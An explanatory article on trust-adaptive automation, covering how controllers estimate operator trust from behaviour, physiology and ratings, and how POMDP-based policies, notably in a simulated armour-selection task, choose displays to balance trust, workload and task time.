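# Automation that adapts to its operator's inferred trust: how the controllers work and when they manipulate

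## What does it mean for a machine to adjust itself to a person's trust?

Trust-adaptive automation estimates how much its user trusts it and changes its behaviour in response. It might show more of its evidence, give a longer explanation or a stronger warning, or hand part of the task back to the user. The idea draws on human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, and on control engineering, which studies how to keep a changing system near a target by measuring and correcting it. Engineers have applied the idea to decision aids, robots and vehicles, and more recently to AI assistants.

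*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which online participants took part in a simulated military search of buildings that might hide gunmen. A robot scouted each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost a further 20 seconds to injury. The robot was right 70% of the time, though participants did not know this figure. The simplest display gave only the robot's finding and recommendation. A more detailed display added a bar showing how much danger the sensors had detected, and the most detailed also included seven thermal images from inside the building. In the adaptive version, software chose one of these displays for each building, using a running estimate of how much the participant trusted the robot and how hard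 the participant was working.

The thermal images are the best evidence available, but reading seven of them for every building takes time, and the aim was to finish quickly. Giving only a recommendation has a different drawback. Gunmen were present half the time, so by the game's figures there is still a 30% chance of meeting them when the robot recommends light armour. Following that advice therefore adds 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), while putting on heavy armour adds 7. A participant with no other information would do better to ignore every recommendation of light armour. A participant who can check the images may be able to identify the empty buildings, where wearing light armour saves 4 seconds each time.

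### What trust ought to match

In a widely used definition, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as a person's attitude that a machine or another person will help them reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they could come to harm. Compliance and reliance are behaviours. Compliance means following a recommendation when the system makes one. Reliance is broader and means leaving part of the job to the machine, which includes doing nothing because no alarm has sounded. Trust affects both, but so do self-confidence, workload and time pressure. For example, an operator who trusts an automatic controller may still leave it off because setting it up takes too long. The distinction matters for adaptive systems because software can record what people do but has to guess at the attitude behind it.

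Trustworthiness is how much a machine deserves trust on the task at hand, and calibrated trust is trust that matches it. Trust that matches only on average is of limited use, because someone could know that the armour robot is right 70% of the time and still not know which 30% of its advice to reject. Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for trust that follows a machine's capability from moment to moment, and the thermal images help people adjust their trust in this way. Other researchers define the terms differently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and found that it is commonly confused with appropriate reliance, so two studies that both report an improvement may have measured different things.

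The standard terms for what goes wrong come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads people to stop checking it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. (They add "abuse", when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result.) Lee and See cite examples of both misuse and disuse. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

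Misplaced trust does not reliably correct itself. People seldom use a system they distrust, so they have few chances to see how it performs and change their minds. People who trust a system highly may monitor it less, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. This is the best general argument for a machine that takes some account of its operator's trust.

### The feedback loop and what it can change

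Engineers call a system open loop if it runs the same way whatever happens. A washing machine that always rinses for ten minutes is open loop, while one that tests the water and stops when it runs clear is closed loop. A decision aid with one fixed display, even a good one, is open loop with respect to trust.

In the armour task, the participant accepts or rejects the recommendation. Software called an estimator uses that choice and the response time to guess the participant's trust and workload, neither of which a sensor can read directly. Workload is the mental effort the task demands at that moment. A rejection suggests low trust, and a slow answer suggests high workload. A control policy, the rule that maps each possible estimate to an action, then picks the display for the next building. The loop is closed because the participant's reaction to that display becomes the estimator's next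 piece of evidence.

The armour controller adjusts transparency, which is the amount and usefulness of the information a system gives about its advice and the reasons for it. More transparency does not reliably help. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people shared control of a robot whose control policy stayed fixed while the display varied. Showing them the robot's full set of internal probabilities did not consistently improve coordination or trust. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which deals with autonomous ships, proposes adjusting the detail, timing and medium of explanations to the risk of the situation and the state of the remote operator. It also cautions that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust.

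Other designs adjust how much information the machine presents to fit the time available for a decision, or change how often it interrupts. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), for instance, a robot collecting objects uses a trust estimate to decide when to ask its human supervisor for help. The most drastic designs change the level of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does. A machine can gather information, analyse it, recommend a decision or carry the decision out, and it can do more or less of each.

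Research reviewed by Lee and See found that people comply more with urgent-sounding warnings even when a high proportion are false alarms. Cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust a website more, and a formal photograph of the author did the same for a research article. A designer can therefore gain some trust without improving the underlying system, and so can software that has learned which adjustments work.

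### A model with a hidden state

Many trust-adaptive controllers are built on a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which the state that matters is hidden. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for such problems from operations research into AI. In the armour task, the four hidden states combine low or high trust with low or high workload. The actions are the things the system does that may change those states, and the controller chooses only one of them, the display. The observations are whether the participant complies and how quickly they respond.

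Two sets of probabilities link these parts. Transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one hidden state to another after a given action, such as from low trust to high after the robot has shown its thermal images. Observation probabilities give the chance of each response in each state, since a person with high trust will usually, but not always, comply. The model is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The reward function is the numerical score that the controller maximises, which in the armour task is made up of penalties for lost seconds.

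Because the controller never observes trust, it works from a belief state, which is its current probability for each hidden state. ("Belief" is only a name for these numbers.) After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the controller updates them by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) × Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here *b* is the old belief and *b′* the new one, *s* and *s′* are the states before and after the action, and ∝ means that the results need rescaling to add up to 1. As an invented example, suppose the controller puts the chance of high trust at 60% and shows the thermal images, after which 90% of high-trust participants stay that way and 20% of low-trust participants move up. The predicted chance of high trust is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. Now the participant rejects the advice, which high-trust participants do 10% of the time and low-trust participants 80%. The weights are 0.62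 × 0.1 = 0.062 for high trust and 0.38 × 0.8 = 0.304 for low, so after rescaling, the chance of high trust is about 17%. But the participant may have rejected the advice only because the images showed an empty building, in which case the update counts good judgement as distrust.

The model is crude in other ways. *When To Seek Help* notes that most models that treat trust as a discrete hidden state give it just two values. Lee and See report that early experience with a machine has a lasting effect on trust, and that trust holds up better when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and improves. A two-state model with no memory captures these effects poorly, but it is small enough to fit to data and to solve.

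Solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected reward over the present and future rounds. The controller may therefore choose a display for its effect on trust several buildings later rather than for the information it gives the participant now. Choosing actions for their effect on trust is steering, whether the effect is good or bad. The mathematics does not distinguish trust that rises because people have seen good evidence from trust that rises because the system has withheld bad evidence. Whether the controller raises or lowers trust depends heavily on the reward. A controller scored on seconds lost will lower trust whenever doubt saves time, but one scored on trust alone would never gain by lowering it. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) describes a "trust-seeking" reward function, from Guo and colleagues, that balances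 trust against team performance.

### From brain signals to trust

Machines that respond to an operator's mental state are older than this mathematics of trust. By the 1980s engineers had proposed "adaptive automation", in which the division of labour between person and machine shifts with demand. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, described an early working version from NASA's Langley Research Center. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp and computed an engagement index by dividing the power of the fast beta waves by the combined power of the slower alpha and theta waves. When engagement fell, the system switched a task to manual so that the operator had to take part. When engagement rose, the system automated the task again. This is negative feedback, which pushes a quantity back whenever it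 drifts. They also reversed the rule to create positive feedback, and judged each candidate index by whether the loop was stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback.

A loop could pass that test without improving the operator's performance. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the original six-person study with 36 people and measured their performance on a tracking task. Among the 18 people whose performance data survived, average error was 11.07 under negative feedback and 12.03 under positive feedback, a difference of about 8%. The gain is real but small, and it is measured against a loop running the wrong way rather than an ordinary fixed system.

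Trust took longer to reach the same point. Muir proposed a model for calibrating people's trust in decision aids in 1987, and in 1994 Lee and Moray described trust with an equation in which a fault's effect is largest immediately and then fades exponentially. Models meant for controllers followed in the 2010s. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2017) fitted one to the responses of 581 people using an obstacle sensor in *Dynamic modeling of trust in human-machine interactions*, with a goodness of fit of about 80% for the general population. Chen and colleagues included trust in a POMDP for a robot in 2018. Jain, Reid and colleagues (2023) still called closed-loop interaction based on states such as trust "a nascent area of research" in *Enabling Human-Aware Autonomy Through Cognitive Modeling and Feedback Control*.

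The problem Freeman saw in the brain-signal loop also applies to trust controllers. Software may hold operators' trust exactly where its designers want it without improving anyone's decisions, so that improvement has to be shown separately. The NASA system changed its operators' state by giving them work to do, but a trust controller can change theirs by choosing what information they get, which raises the question of what prevents it from manipulating them instead of helping them.

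## How can a machine estimate trust that it cannot observe?

A trust-adaptive controller needs a new estimate of trust each time it acts, which may be every few seconds. It can ask operators how much they trust the machine, take readings from their bodies, or infer their trust from what they do. It can also estimate trust without any data from the operator, using the machine's own record of successes and failures and assuming that trust follows that record. Asking is the most direct method, and researchers often use it to check the others.

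### Asking people

AI researchers most often measure trust with a 12-item questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), which treats distrust as the low end of trust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,485 people who watched and rated both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single scale fitted the answers poorly, and the fit became acceptable only when the researchers separated the seven items about trust from the five about distrust. If they are right, a person can be high on both, perhaps impressed by a system's record but still afraid of what it might do. A controller that tracks only a single value from low to high trust cannot represent that combination.

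It is impractical to answer 12 questions before every decision, so experiments that track trust over time use simpler questions. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, had 21 roboticists supervise a simulated drone as it followed roads and coastlines. Every 5 to 10 seconds, a vibrating gamepad prompted them to press a button to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. In pilot runs, people often pressed "gained" or "lost" by accident. Xu then told participants to press "unchanged" by default, but several still found it hard to resist pressing the other buttons.

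Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after each question they answered with an AI's help. They found that giving the rating did not change how much people relied on the AI. However, Scharowski and colleagues caution that single questions are less suited to measuring complex attitudes than full questionnaires, so the ratings that researchers use to judge other trust estimates are themselves rough.

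### Reading the body

Sensors could in principle track trust without interrupting the operator. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, recorded scalp electrical activity and skin conductance while people used a simulated car's obstacle detector. The detector was always right in some stretches and right half the time in others. They cut the recordings of 45 people into one-second pieces and trained software to sort them into "trust" and "distrust". Choosing the most informative features separately for each person improved the average accuracy but made training slower.

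The researchers labelled every piece from a reliable stretch "trust" and every piece from a faulty stretch "distrust", whatever the participant thought at the time. The software's accuracy therefore measures how well it can tell whether a person is facing a good detector or a bad one. The researchers support the labels with an online version of the experiment, in which average trust was high in the reliable stretches and low in the faulty ones. That is reasonable evidence about the group, but a participant who was slow to lose faith in a failing detector would still be labelled distrustful from the first faulty trial.

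Skin conductance responds to arousal in general. Researchers also use it to measure stress and anxiety, and earlier work by Khawaji and colleagues found that both trust and mental load affect it. A controller that tracks the two separately could not easily determine from this signal which had changed. The recording conditions were also demanding. Participants kept their hands still on a desk in a room held at 72–74°F, and the researchers had to discard two of the nine scalp channels because eye movements and blinks had contaminated them.

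Eye tracking needs less equipment on the body. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) describes work by Lu and Sarter that infers trust from how long the gaze rests on one point and how far it travels across the display. Guo and Yang object that physiological sensors in general can be intrusive or sensitive to noise.

### What one refusal does to the estimate

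Behaviour is easy to collect because the machine already records it. Akash and colleagues based the armour controller's estimates on compliance, which earlier studies had linked to trust, and response time, which they had linked to workload. They fitted their model to data from 196 people, each of whom searched three sets of 15 buildings. To model trust, they looked for two hidden states, and probabilities of moving between them, that made the recorded sequences of agreement and refusal as likely as possible. They did not use participants' own reports of trust in the fitting, and "high trust" is their name for the state in which people nearly always agree.

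The workload half of the model works the same way, with about 1.19 seconds separating fast responses from slow ones. The fitted average response times are about 0.7 seconds for low workload and 3 seconds for high.

The fitted trust figures show how the controller reacts to a single response. At the start, the chance of high trust is 0.8714. A person with high trust agrees with probability 0.9787, and a person with low trust with probability 0.0029. Suppose the participant refuses the first recommendation. Leaving out the transition step, which allows for trust changing between buildings, Bayes' rule gives these weights:

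- high trust: 0.8714 × (1 − 0.9787) ≈ 0.0186
- low trust: 0.1286 × (1 − 0.0029) ≈ 0.1282

After one refusal, the weights, rescaled to add up to 1, put the chance of high trust at about 0.13. If the participant agrees with the next recommendation, the weights become 0.13 × 0.9787 and 0.87 × 0.0029, and the chance of high trust rises to about 0.98, which is higher than before the refusal. The estimate therefore closely follows the participant's last response.

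The transition step does little to turn this into a lasting attitude. When the robot recommends heavy armour, the fitted chance of moving to high trust is above 91%. The model therefore gives high trust a high probability before the participant has reacted, almost regardless of what happened at the previous building.

### Why compliance is not the same as trust

Akash and colleagues explain the 91% figure as conservative behaviour. Wearing heavy armour unnecessarily wastes a little time, while wearing light armour at the wrong moment wastes a lot, so people accept cautious advice even from a robot they doubt. If so, the state called "trust" partly reflects how people feel about risk.

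In an extreme case, a participant might decide to wear heavy armour in every building and never read the robot's recommendations. The controller would count this as agreement whenever the robot recommended heavy armour and as refusal whenever it recommended light. Its estimate of trust would repeatedly collapse and recover, even though the participant had formed no opinion of the robot.

What a refusal means also depends on how distrustful people make their choices. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) compares a "disuse" model, in which people with low trust ignore the robot and use their own judgement, with a "reverse psychology" model, in which they do the opposite of what it recommends. With only two kinds of armour to choose from, someone who ignored the robot would still agree with it fairly often by coincidence, and half the time if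 they tossed a coin. The low-trust state in the armour model agrees 0.29% of the time. That rate fits someone doing the opposite of the advice much better than someone ignoring it, but the best fit is a state that simply records refusals.

Srinivasan and Thomason collected ratings of trust as well as behaviour, so their figures give some idea of how much a refusal reveals. The rate at which people switched to the AI's answer rose with reported trust, with correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95. However, these correlations are between group averages, and averaging removes most of the variation that a controller has to deal with. Doctors in the study rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise, so a rejection was 1.7 times as likely when trust was low. In the armour model, a refusal is about 47 times as likely under low trust. If the chance of high trust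 starts at the same 0.8714, a refusal would lower it to about 0.80 using the doctors' figures, compared with 0.13 in the armour model.

The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and the doctors' figures cover only correct advice that conflicted with their first opinion. Still, one would expect a difference of this size, because the fitting procedure could freely adjust its hidden state to match behaviour, while people's ratings were not adjusted in this way. Xu found a different mismatch between ratings and behaviour. When participants repeated the same routes, their trust ratings changed, but they took control from the drone about as often as before.

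A controller that aims only to save time does not seem to need an estimate of trust as an attitude. It needs to predict whether the person will follow the next recommendation, and any state that predicts this is useful, whatever it is called. Whether that state is actually trust matters when designers claim to have calibrated someone's trust, or when the remedy depends on the cause. Someone who doubts the robot's sensors may want to see the evidence, but for someone who simply dislikes risk, showing it may only add delay.

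### Models that use more than the last response

A machine can avoid reading too much into a single act by combining it with other evidence. OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model that Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced in 2015, does this for a person supervising a robot. It treats trust as a number between 0 and 1, divides the range into 300 levels, and keeps a probability for each. Every few seconds it predicts the person's trust and then corrects the prediction.

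The prediction comes from the robot's performance, scored from 0 to 1:

expected trust = previous trust + *a* + *b* × performance + *c* × change in performance

The constants differ from person to person. For one participant, Xu reports *a* = −0.0089, *b* = 0.0153 and *c* = 0.0029. Three seconds of good work by the drone therefore raise this person's trust by 0.0064. The first three seconds of failure lower it by 0.0118, and each further three seconds of failure lower it by 0.0089.

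OPTIMo corrects its estimate using the supervisor's behaviour. It raises the probability of the trust levels at which the supervisor's latest action would have been likely and lowers the rest. It also uses button presses and occasional ratings as evidence, allowing for accidental presses. It treats taking control as a sign of low or falling trust, but includes a term for outside reasons, such as wanting the drone to follow a different road. An intervention therefore doesn't have to count as distrust if the machine can detect the other reason for it. The armour model includes no alternative explanation for a refusal.

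Xu fitted a separate model to each of the 21 participants using their first five sessions and tested it on their last five. The typical error in predicted trust ratings was 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale when the model updated every three seconds, and 0.12 when it updated once per session. Predicted and reported trust were significantly correlated for only a third of the participants. With just five test ratings per person, a real relationship could easily fail to reach significance, so this result is weak evidence either way.

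Guo and Yang take the other route and leave behaviour out. Their model keeps two running totals, α for successes and β for failures, which define a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1. The estimate of trust is the mean of that distribution:

estimated trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed, usually larger, amount to β. Suppose a success adds 20, a failure adds 50, and a person starts with α = 60 and β = 40, so that trust is 0.60. One success raises it to 80/120, or 0.67, while one failure lowers it to 60/150, or 0.40. After long experience the totals might be 600 and 400. Trust is again 0.60, but now a success raises it only to 0.61 and a failure lowers it only to 0.57. The model thus reproduces the experimental findings that failures usually affect trust more than successes do and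 that trust becomes more stable with experience. It also implies that trust can settle well below reliability. With these weights, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time ends up at 18/(18 + 5), or about 0.78.

Because the model does not use compliance, it cannot confuse caution with trust. It does, however, need each person's trust ratings to estimate their starting totals and weights. Guo and Yang tested it on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with simulated drones. With ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, the model's typical error was 0.072. The error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials.

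An adapted OPTIMo scored 0.139 on the same data, but Guo and Yang had removed its behavioural inputs to make the models comparable, so the score is weak evidence of how OPTIMo performs in normal use. They also did not compare their model with the simplest baseline, which repeats the person's last rating until the next one arrives. That baseline could do well once trust has settled.

Some people did not fit the pattern. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", whose ratings swung widely, and another "disbelievers", whose ratings stayed low throughout. The model also requires data on whether the robot succeeded immediately after each task. This is available at once when a drone looks for threats in an experiment, but it might take weeks for a medical assistant.

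### Do the estimates match what people report?

Srinivasan and Thomason ran a more demanding test, in which the estimators had only the interaction to work from and no ratings from the person. They tried four simple formulas and a linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of its inputs. They set these up using 45 sessions and tested them on 900 interactions from 30 others. They measured each method's correlation with reported trust and its F1 score for detecting moments of high and low trust. F1 combines the share of a method's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. A perfect method scores 1, and one for which both shares are half scores 0.5.

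| What the estimator uses | Correlation with reported trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy over the last five questions | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.458 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's own | 0.248 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| Running record of the AI's results, with recent ones counting more | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.447 |
| The same record, weighted by the AI's stated confidence | 0.430 | 0.486 | 0.423 |
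| Linear regression on the change in trust | 0.509 | 0.392 | 0.498 |

Even the best correlation, 0.509, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in reported trust. The F1 scores matter more for a controller that acts only when trust is very high or very low. With scores this low, it would often act at the wrong moment and often fail to act at the right one. Srinivasan and Thomason's own experiments with adaptive assistance used the trust that people reported instead of estimates, so their results show what an assistant could do if it knew its user's trust.

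Predicting what people will do looks more promising. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed people an AI's answers with confidence scores, asked whether each answer was right, and let them bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. A neural network with a memory of earlier rounds was right 85% of the time when predicting whether people would agree with the AI, against 69% for always making the same guess. Adding a summary of earlier rounds to the current confidence score cut one type of model's average error in predicting the size of bets from 2.9 cents to 2.0 cents.

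The bet serves as a stand-in for trust, but like compliance, it may not reflect trust. People bet on whether their own verdict is right, so someone certain that the AI is wrong will also bet heavily.

None of the five estimators in the table uses what users write, and Srinivasan and Thomason suggest training or prompting language models to judge trust from the conversation. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025) gives a language model a related task. In one case study, the model reads five successive conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student, and after each it answers questions about their goals and the trust between them. The researchers noticed during the analysis that one question did not specify whose trust the model should assess, or in whom. The study also concerns trust between two people rather than a user's trust in the AI, so it does not show whether conversation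 would give a controller better estimates than the formulas above. The weak scores of those formulas do not show that a capable language model would do badly, either. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model's estimates with users' own ratings, message by message.

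## How does a controller decide how much information to show?

To choose a display, the controller needs an estimate of the person's trust, a prediction of how each display is likely to change their trust and workload, and a way to score the results. Akash and colleagues worked out the prediction and the scoring for the armour task. Theirs is the fullest published design of this kind, and most of its choices follow from a few numbers.

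### What each display did to trust and workload

Three things can move a participant between the model's four states of trust and workload: the robot's current recommendation, whether its previous recommendation was right, and which of the three displays appears. The controller can choose only the display. There are 12 combinations of these factors, and for each one the model must include the probability that trust will change and the probability that workload will change.

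To limit the number of unknowns, Akash and colleagues assumed that trust and workload change independently, that trust affects only whether people comply, and that workload affects only how quickly they answer. This leaves 48 transition probabilities to estimate instead of 144. They acknowledge that trust and workload may influence each other.

Of the 221 people who completed the game, the researchers excluded 25 who took more than about 40 seconds on any one answer, suspecting that they were not paying attention. The other 196 saw each display for a third of their buildings, in random order, and made about 8,800 decisions in total.

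The fitted model predicts that showing more information often makes people who already trust the robot more likely to lose that trust. In three of the four combinations of recommendation and previous outcome, the thermal images were the display most likely to move a participant from high trust to low. The exception was advice to wear heavy armour after a mistake. Showing the recommendation alone was usually the least likely to raise low trust, but it was the best way to keep trust high after a correct recommendation. When the robot advised heavy armour, the sensor bar was the most likely to raise low trust. The best display therefore depends on the participant's current trust, the risk of following the advice, and what happened at the last building.

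Akash and colleagues interpret the effect of the images as good calibration, reasoning that people who can see the evidence notice bad advice and trust the robot less. That is plausible, but the model counts even a well-founded refusal as a sign of low trust, so the finding may mean only that people reject more bad advice when they can check it.

Participants with high workload were most likely to stay that way when they saw the images. But they were also more likely to stay that way with the recommendation alone than with the sensor bar, which showed more information. With only the recommendation, they may have had too little information and hesitated.

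Similar experiments only partly agree with these results. Akash, Polson and colleagues (2019), who fitted an earlier version of the model in *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback*, also found that high transparency tended to raise low trust and lower high trust, but in their data it always tended to increase workload. *Collaborative Decision Making with Responsible AI* (2024) reports a new fit to data from 30 students working with a threat detector that was right 80% of the time. The fuller displays added one to three probability readings instead of images. Showing only the detector's verdict was most likely to cause high workload, and adding one reading raised trust less than adding two or three.

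Thirty people is a small sample for a model with 16 combinations, and people can't check a probability reading the way they can check a photograph. Still, both studies found the dependence on risk and on the person's current state, though they didn't find the same ranking of the displays. A designer would probably have to refit the model for each new interface.

### Rewarding trust, or rewarding results

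The transition probabilities predict a display's effects, and a reward function specifies how desirable those effects are. In the second part of their study, Akash, Reid and Jain (2019) tried two reward functions on an earlier version of the game. Searching a building took 15 seconds in protective gear and 5 seconds without it, but an injury added two minutes. The robot was right 80% of the time. The first reward function deducted 1 point for low trust, 1 point for high workload and nothing for mistakes. The second made the same deductions for trust and workload, but also deducted 25 points for wearing the gear needlessly and 250 for meeting danger without it.

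The two functions led to nearly opposite policies. When the robot reported no danger, the controller scored only on trust and workload gave the fullest display to participants who probably had low trust, to raise that trust. The controller that was also scored on mistakes gave more information to participants who probably had high trust, so that they could catch the robot's errors.

Raising trust at that point was a bad idea, judging by the game's figures. A participant who believed a report of "no danger" spent 29 seconds on average (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 125), while one who ignored it and wore the gear spent 15. Eighty-one people played under both policies, in random order. They suffered significantly fewer injuries under the policy that took mistakes into account, though they answered more slowly. The number of correct decisions did not differ significantly, which suggests that they mostly replaced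 mistakes that caused injuries with unnecessary caution. Both policies also led to fewer injuries than a mission with a randomly chosen display, but that mission always came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Akash and colleagues concluded that raising trust is not always beneficial and that designers should optimise task performance.

### Deriving the reward from seconds lost

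The penalties of 25 and 250 were the researchers' own choices. For the 2020 controller, they used the game's own costs: 3 seconds in light armour, or 23 with an injury, and 7 in heavy. The chance of meeting gunmen is 30% when the robot advises light armour and 70% when it advises heavy, so the average costs in seconds are:

| Robot's advice | Participant follows it | Participant refuses it |
|---|---|---|
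| Light armour | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 | 7 |
| Heavy armour | 7 | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23 = 17 |

The controller tracks trust, so the next step converts these into costs for each trust state:

expected cost = p(agree) × cost of following + p(refuse) × cost of refusing

With the fitted rates of agreement (97.87% for high trust and 0.29% for low), the expected loss when the robot advises light armour is 8.96 seconds if trust is high and 7.01 if it is low. When the robot advises heavy armour, the expected loss is 7.21 seconds if trust is high and 16.97 if it is low. The controller's reward is the negative of this loss, so low trust improves it by about 2 seconds when the robot advises light armour, and high trust improves it by nearly 10 seconds when the robot advises heavy armour.

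The gain from lowering trust depends on how often the robot is right. If it is right with probability *r*, following its advice to wear light armour takes an average of 3 + 20(1 − *r*) seconds, which is less than 7 only when *r* is above 0.8. If the robot were right 90% of the time, the controller would gain from higher trust whatever the advice. The gain also depends on how the game is scored. In *Collaborative Decision Making with Responsible AI*, accepting a verdict of "no threat" earned 12 points on average and rejecting it lost 3, while accepting a verdict of "threat" earned 3 and rejecting it lost 12. A controller built on those scores would gain nothing by lowering trust.

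The armour reward is highest when participants refuse every recommendation of light armour and accept every recommendation of heavy armour. They would then wear heavy armour in every building, at 7 seconds each, and would do just as well without the robot.

### Balancing good decisions against quick ones

The reward also includes a penalty for slow answers. Akash and colleagues set this at the average response time for each workload state, which is about 0.70 seconds for low workload and 2.97 for high. They combined the two parts using a weight, ζ (zeta), between 0 and 1:

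total reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

Both parts are in seconds. At ζ = 0.50, a second spent thinking counts the same as a second lost in the search, so the controller minimises total time, as the participants were trying to do. At ζ = 0.91, a second lost in the search counts about 10 times as much as a second spent thinking, and at ζ = 0.95 it counts 19 times as much.

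An invented example shows how the weight ζ can change the display. Suppose the robot advises light armour, and adding the images to the recommendation lowers the chance of high trust from 95% to 80% but raises the chance of high workload from 40% to 70%. The fall in trust saves about 0.29 seconds (0.15 × 1.95), and the extra workload adds about 0.68 seconds (0.30 × 2.27). At ζ = 0.50, the controller shows the recommendation alone. At ζ = 0.91, the weighted saving is about 0.27 seconds and the weighted addition about 0.06, so the controller shows the images too. The choice changes at a ζ of about 0.70.

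### Looking ahead to later buildings

The controller also counts a display's effects at later buildings, but discounts them by a factor of 0.9375 per building. A second saved 15 buildings from now therefore counts about 38% as much as a second saved immediately. Akash and colleagues chose the factor to suit missions of 15 buildings.

In the fitted model, however, the controller gains little by protecting trust for later, because advice to wear heavy armour nearly always restores it. If the images lower someone's trust at one building, the model predicts that their trust will usually recover by the time high trust is useful.

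Finding the exact best policy for a POMDP takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of actions and observations. Akash and colleagues instead used an approximation called Q-MDP. As *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes it, the method assumes that all uncertainty about the hidden state disappears after one step. For the armour task, it works as follows:

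1. Pretend that the controller can see trust and workload directly. For each state *s* and display *a*, calculate Q(*s*, *a*), the total discounted reward to expect from showing *a* now and the best display at every later building.
2. The controller cannot choose the robot's future recommendations or decide whether they will be right, so average over them. Light and heavy armour are equally likely, and the previous recommendation is wrong 30% of the time.
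3. At each building, use the current belief state *b*, updated from the participant's last response, and choose the display with the highest value of Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a).

The drawback comes from the first step, because a calculation that assumes the person's state is about to become known places no value on finding it out. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) points out that solvers of this kind do not take actions whose only benefit is information. An instructor who could not tell whether a trainee trusted the robot or was merely cautious might hold back the images once to see what the trainee did. A Q-MDP controller would hold them back only if that already looked like the best choice for other reasons.

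How much this matters depends on the task. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) compares several solvers in simulation. Those using Q-MDP coped with swinging up a pendulum, where gathering information was not critical, but did badly at a navigation task in which the agent had to detour to a well-lit area to find out where it was.

The armour task is probably closer to the pendulum. The participant answers at every building whatever the display shows, and the model treats one answer as almost conclusive evidence of trust, so the controller has little left to find out. But that certainty comes from how the model defines trust. If a refusal is much weaker evidence, as the doctors' behaviour in Srinivasan and Thomason's study suggests, testing the person's reactions would be more useful, and Q-MDP would lose more by never doing it.

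### What participants see under each policy

The finished policy is a set of four maps, one for each combination of recommendation and previous outcome. Each map gives the display to use based on the estimated chance that the operator's trust is high and the estimated chance that their workload is high.

At ζ = 0.50, the controller never shows the thermal images, because they slow people down too much. It shows the recommendation either alone or, more often, with the sensor bar. When the robot advises light armour, the controller adds the bar if trust and workload are both probably high. If the previous recommendation was right, it also adds the bar at lower levels of trust, because the participant is then more likely to follow bad advice. When the robot advises heavy armour, the controller always acts to raise trust or keep it high. It shows the bar to people who probably have low trust,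 and also to people with high trust if the robot has just made a mistake. If the robot was right last time, people with high trust and low workload get only the recommendation.

At ζ = 0.91, the controller shows the images when trust is very likely to be high, which in practice mostly means that the participant accepted the robot's advice at the previous building. Someone designing the display by intuition might well do the reverse and show the images to people who had just refused the advice. At ζ = 0.95, the controller shows the images more widely.

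Akash and colleagues note a weakness in the data behind all three policies. Each participant in the original experiment had the same display for a whole mission, whereas the controller can change the display at every building. The model omits any effect that the changes themselves might have on trust or workload. Akash and colleagues later tested the three policies with new participants.

### What the reward leaves out

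The reward formula doesn't account for how the thermal images help people tell which buildings are empty. It bases the chance of gunmen only on the robot's recommendation, so after the robot recommends light armour, it uses 30% whether the participant studied the images or guessed. A display can therefore improve the score only by changing trust or workload.

When the robot advises light armour, a participant who reads the images perfectly would accept the advice in the 70% of buildings that are empty and refuse it in the 30% that are not. The real average cost is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7, or 4.2 seconds. The formula accounts only for the rate of agreement, so it gives 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 7, or 8.4 seconds, twice the real cost. For advice to wear heavy armour, the real cost is 5.8 seconds and the formula gives 10.

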